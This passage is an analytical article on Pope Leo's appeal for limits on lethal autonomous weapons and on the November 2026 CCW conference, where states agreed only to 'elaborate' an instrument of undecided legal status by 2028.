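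Such influence can also be slow and hard to see. An officer or engineer who has read the encyclical might ask for a better way to stop a weapon without mentioning the Pope. Albert, the Catholic security scholar, shows that people in the field are taking Leo seriously, but responded by arguing for responsible military AI.

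## Did states take the steps the Pope asked for?

Mostly they didn't. Three weeks after Leo's address, the parties to the CCW agreed to spend two more years drafting a document on autonomous weapons. They didn't decide whether it would be binding or commit to banning anything. Around 100 of the 128 parties had wanted binding rules soon, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia, the United States and Israel were opposed, and under the CCW's procedure any one of them could have blocked an agreement.

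### Why one state can stop the others

The CCW dates from 1980. Most of its rules about particular weapons are in its five protocols, which cover weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the laser protocol, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

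Under the consensus rule, Russia can prevent the other 127 parties from writing a protocol on autonomous weapons, even though the protocol would not bind Russia unless it chose to join.

The Holy See has the same veto, but a veto is more useful to a government that prefers the status quo. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so a government that opposes one loses very little if the talks collapse. Treaty supporters would lose the forum where they hoped to negotiate, which gives them more reason to give way as a deadline approaches.

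The CCW has had a poor record in recent decades. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is nearly right, although states added a protocol in 2003 that mostly concerns clearing unexploded ammunition after a war. They last tightened the rules on a weapon, the landmine, in 1996.

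### What thirteen years had produced

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, set up the expert group in 2016 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In December 2021 the experts couldn't agree on a way forward before the Sixth Review Conference. Monsignor John Putzer, then running the Vatican's mission in Geneva, told the conference that the Holy See was disappointed (Vatican News, *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, 2021).

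In 2023 the parties gave the experts a new mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were thus supposed to list what a document might contain, without writing it or deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners couldn't watch the parties agree on this mandate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The parties skipped the general debate at their annual meeting in November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes.

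The experts agreed on their elements on 4 September 2026. Their definition and measures for human control are close to those in the December 2025 draft, but the new text leaves out cases where the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and the moment. That would exclude most Ukrainian drones whose pilots pick out a vehicle before the software takes over. The experts also wrote that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, which closely resembles Leo's complaint about leaders who shirk it.

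According to 日本時事新聞, the Red Cross objected that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any prohibition or restriction and had only restated general principles of the law of war. The text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one.

By then António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross, had scaled back their own request. In October 2023 they had jointly asked states to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, but in August 2026 they asked states to use the November conference to start negotiations.

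### What the Holy See asked for

The Holy See submitted its own position paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, to the conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the paper's main request, a moratorium on developing and using these weapons, with "a clear and specific prohibition" on those that target human beings and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

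This is much more precise than the "concrete steps" Leo had mentioned in October, and in the long run it is narrower than a total ban. A total ban would permanently forbid a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles. The moratorium might suspend its use, if it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but the specific prohibition wouldn't cover it as long as it could be relied on not to hit an aircraft with people in it.

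The prohibition resembles the Red Cross's 2021 position, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict all others. Both would outlaw the drones in the river example. But the Red Cross asks whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do, while the Holy See asks whether anyone should expect it to kill by accident. A predictable weapon could still fail the Holy See's test if its makers know that it mistakes a bus for an army truck once in every thousand attacks.

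That test is also stricter than the legal rule of proportionality, which permits some civilian deaths. How much stricter depends on whether "use" means a single attack or a whole campaign, which negotiators would need to decide. With one error in a thousand, nobody would expect a single attack to go wrong, but an army that planned a thousand attacks should expect one wrongful strike on average and would have about a 63% chance of at least one.

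It is also unclear what the Holy See wants to do about munitions that find and attack tanks on their own. The Red Cross would allow them, within limits and under supervision, because a tank is a military object. The crew's deaths are foreseeable, so they are hardly accidental, but the munition is designed to detect a vehicle rather than a person. Read very literally, the specific prohibition would not cover these deaths, but Leo's rule would. The Holy See therefore presumably regards a weapon aimed at an occupied tank as one that targets people, but a treaty would have to state this explicitly.

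In the paper, the Holy See also argued for the moratorium by warning that unforeseen interactions between opposing algorithms could start "a rapid and uncontrollable escalation". If each side's weapons fire automatically when the other side's move, two armies could be at war before either government decided to fight. This danger doesn't depend on what the weapons are aimed at, which may be why the Holy See wants a pause on all of them while states work out the narrower prohibition.

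### What governments brought to Geneva

On 29 October, the day before Leo's address, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained.

The proposals for Geneva differed more than that vote suggests. This table uses 日本時事新聞's comparison of the working papers with the decision that states eventually took.

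| | What the experts would write | When | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary guidelines | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Two-year compromise | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

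The chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed two years to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating an instrument without first settling whether it would be binding, according to the Reuters preview in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). France and Germany had been among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), so the two countries seem to have been preparing to compromise before the conference began.

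In a paper dated 4 November, the United States gave four reasons for preferring guidelines. It argued that states can revise them as technology changes and can follow them without waiting for parliamentary ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody has shown that new legal limits are necessary.

The argument about speed has some merit, though it sounds odd from a government that wanted until the end of 2029 to produce a first version. The protocol on blinding lasers came into force 33 months after states adopted it. If states had adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in November 2027, at that pace it would have come into force in August 2030, eight months after the American guidelines. But the landmine treaty took only 15 months from signature, and states can ignore guidelines.

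Whether existing law is enough depends on what it is for. If it is meant to protect civilians, the United States has a reasonable argument, because the principle of distinction already applies to every weapon. The Red Cross disagrees, saying existing law doesn't sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Leo has a further reason to disagree, because the drones at the river could comply with existing law and still break his rule.

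Russia didn't publicly state a position before the conference. It had resisted binding proposals in the past, and Reuters lists it among the governments that consider existing law sufficient.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the adoption of the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). Russia kept out the European Union, which attends the CCW as an observer. The other parties met informally instead. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, according to its final document.

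*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. A clear majority backed the two-year proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. Delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the weaker phrase from 2023, and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

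On Friday afternoon a new text appeared, for a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. The Russian delegation's head reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority then weakened the text step by step:

- The "framework protocol" became a protocol.
- The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol".
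- That presumption disappeared, leaving an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- At about 2 a.m. the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone, because Russia reportedly objected to both.

The diplomats announced their agreement at 4.30 on Saturday morning, according to Foulkes (2026), in NPR's *Killer robots*.

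Løvold favours a treaty, and Lex International, which publishes his newsletter, campaigns on international law, but other sources support the main points of his account. The Guardian also reported that an all-night session had failed to overcome Russia's objections, and Reuters blamed Russian opposition for the weak result. The final document does not contain the verb "negotiate", though it does not name any objectors either. Because the talks were closed, the exact times, the intermediate wordings and the story about Moscow's instructions come largely from Løvold and the people he spoke to.

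He is less convincing when he writes that Russia and the United States "got what they had sought". The United States had asked for five years and an explicitly non-binding result, but it got two years, and whether the result will be binding is still undecided. By his own account, it was also Russia, not the United States, that refused the decisive words on the last night.

He focuses on the two powers, but two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). A Brazilian diplomat said that supporters of a treaty, including Ireland, Austria and Brazil, softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Any of them could have vetoed the weak text, but that would only have ended the talks.

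### What the new mandate commits them to

Under the final decision, the experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. They will specify how the law of war applies to these weapons, suggest measures to help states follow it, and consider whether to codify or develop it further. In 2028 they must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

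The change of verb may matter less than campaigners suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, on a proposal Russia itself sponsored, and five years later there was a treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention. It seems more serious that the word "protocol" also disappeared in Geneva, along with the only description of what the text would do to any weapon.

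States have made some progress. For three years the experts could only collect elements for an instrument, and now they have to write it. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the glass could be seen as half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a press release in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward". A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry was partly praising its own work.

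A single state can now block a protocol at two stages, because the experts must agree by consensus to recommend one and the parties must then agree by consensus to adopt it. The experts also have 20 days in total, fewer than under either plan for a protocol. The two-year compromise would have given them 30 days, and the seven states' proposal 25. Ten days of meetings cost an estimated $348,700, so money can't be the reason for the shorter schedule.

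No state has accepted a moratorium or a new limit on any weapon. The parties took out the reference to prohibitions, so it is difficult to call their drafting work a step towards a ban. Leo's request was loose enough, however, that a defender of the outcome could call the work a concrete step. The outcome of the August appeal is clearer, because Guterres and Spoljaric had asked for negotiations on a binding instrument and the parties declined to start them.

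### Could anyone check a ban?

A practical objection to any ban is that nobody could verify it. A piloted drone and one that selects its own targets may be the same machine with different software, so an owner could show inspectors only piloted drones and install an update the next day.

The treaties on landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) have no standing body of inspectors either. Their members declare what they have, destroy it by a deadline and report every year, and campaigners publish their own checks. This has worked quite well. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and in December 2023 Peru destroyed the last cluster munitions that any member of the cluster munitions treaty had declared.

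These examples show that many governments keep their word without inspectors, but they don't fully answer the objection. People can count mines and blow them up. Replacing them takes months and factories, which gives a state's neighbours some warning, whereas a state that gave up autonomous targeting might bring it back overnight.

The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is a closer comparison. It bans one use of a common technology, since armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and it has no inspections. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used a blinding laser weapon in war, and no army is known to have used one since. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging comparison. It also bans one use of a common technology and has no inspections, but the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

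Whether states keep a weapons ban may depend on how much their armies want the weapon. Blinding lasers offered armies little that a rifle didn't, while the Soviet leadership thought germ weapons were worth the risk of being caught. Armies badly want autonomous weapons, so cheating on a ban is a real danger.

The Ukrainian investigators' work on drone wreckage suggests that some checking is possible after an attack. A ban on weapons that target people might be easier to police than one on autonomy in general, because engineers could test whether captured software looks for human figures. It would still be hard to prove that a particular attack involved no pilot unless the attacker handed over its records. A treaty could require states to keep such records, much as the Senate committee wants the Pentagon to do, but an army accused of a crime would have a reason to destroy them.

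### A treaty without the major powers

Another objection is that the states with the most advanced weapons wouldn't join. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but it still seems to have saved many lives. The campaigners' *Landmine Monitor* recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, though clearance work and the end of several wars explain part of the fall. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the Gulf War of 1991, although no treaty banned it from using them.

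The gains have proved fragile, and recorded casualties were above 6,000 again in 2024. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared Russia. In October 2025 the Holy See (2025) had told the UN that such withdrawals were "of grave concern" and that the same concern applied to weapons without meaningful human control.

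The cluster munitions treaty has had a similar history. Neither Russia nor Ukraine belongs to it, and each has used cluster munitions against the other. The United States, also not a member, began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

Treaties like these restrain their members and can discredit a weapon among states that have not joined. They come under strain when a member borders a hostile country that never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably come under strain sooner, because armies had come to see mines as a minor weapon, while both sides in Ukraine treat drones as central to the war. A treaty without Russia would not solve this problem for Russia's neighbours.

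Waiting for the major powers is also risky, since they may never join. The best argument for patience is again the laser protocol, which the United States, Russia and China all joined. Japan's government argued for patience in 2024, telling the UN that effective rules need states with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 sympathises, pointing out that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours. But the big powers gave up blinding lasers when they had little use for them, and autonomous weapons become more useful to them every year.

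### Leaving Geneva

The earlier treaties on mines and cluster munitions both began with a failure at the CCW. When a review conference in 1996 produced only limited rules on mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they signed one in Ottawa 14 months later. In November 2006 another review conference refused to start negotiations on cluster munitions. Norway then invited willing governments to separate talks, and the treaty was ready in May 2008. The organisers of both negotiations didn't let reluctant powers block the text.

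Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and the Holy See were all in the small group that led the cluster munitions talks. The four states are also among the seven that wanted a protocol within a year. If Leo wants his diplomats to do more than submit papers in Geneva, they can draw on the Holy See's experience of leading those earlier talks.

The General Assembly offers another route, because it can decide by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the same text by a vote a few days later. It also mandated the negotiations for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 without any of the nuclear powers. In October 163 states voted to ask the CCW to negotiate, which suggests that a mandate on autonomous weapons could pass in the Assembly too. But some of those states, such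 as governments that want to stay close to the United States, might not vote to bypass the CCW.

No government seems to have announced such a process in the two weeks after the conference. Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem will have to pursue legal rules "elsewhere", and Elke Schwarz, a political theorist he quotes, questioned whether the present framework is viable. The Red Cross said it regretted the outcome and renewed its call for a treaty. On 24 November Spoljaric told the UN Security Council, where Russia and the United States also have vetoes, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

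The new mandate may delay a move elsewhere, because cautious governments can say they want to wait for the experts' report. The experts meet again from 1 to 5 March 2027.
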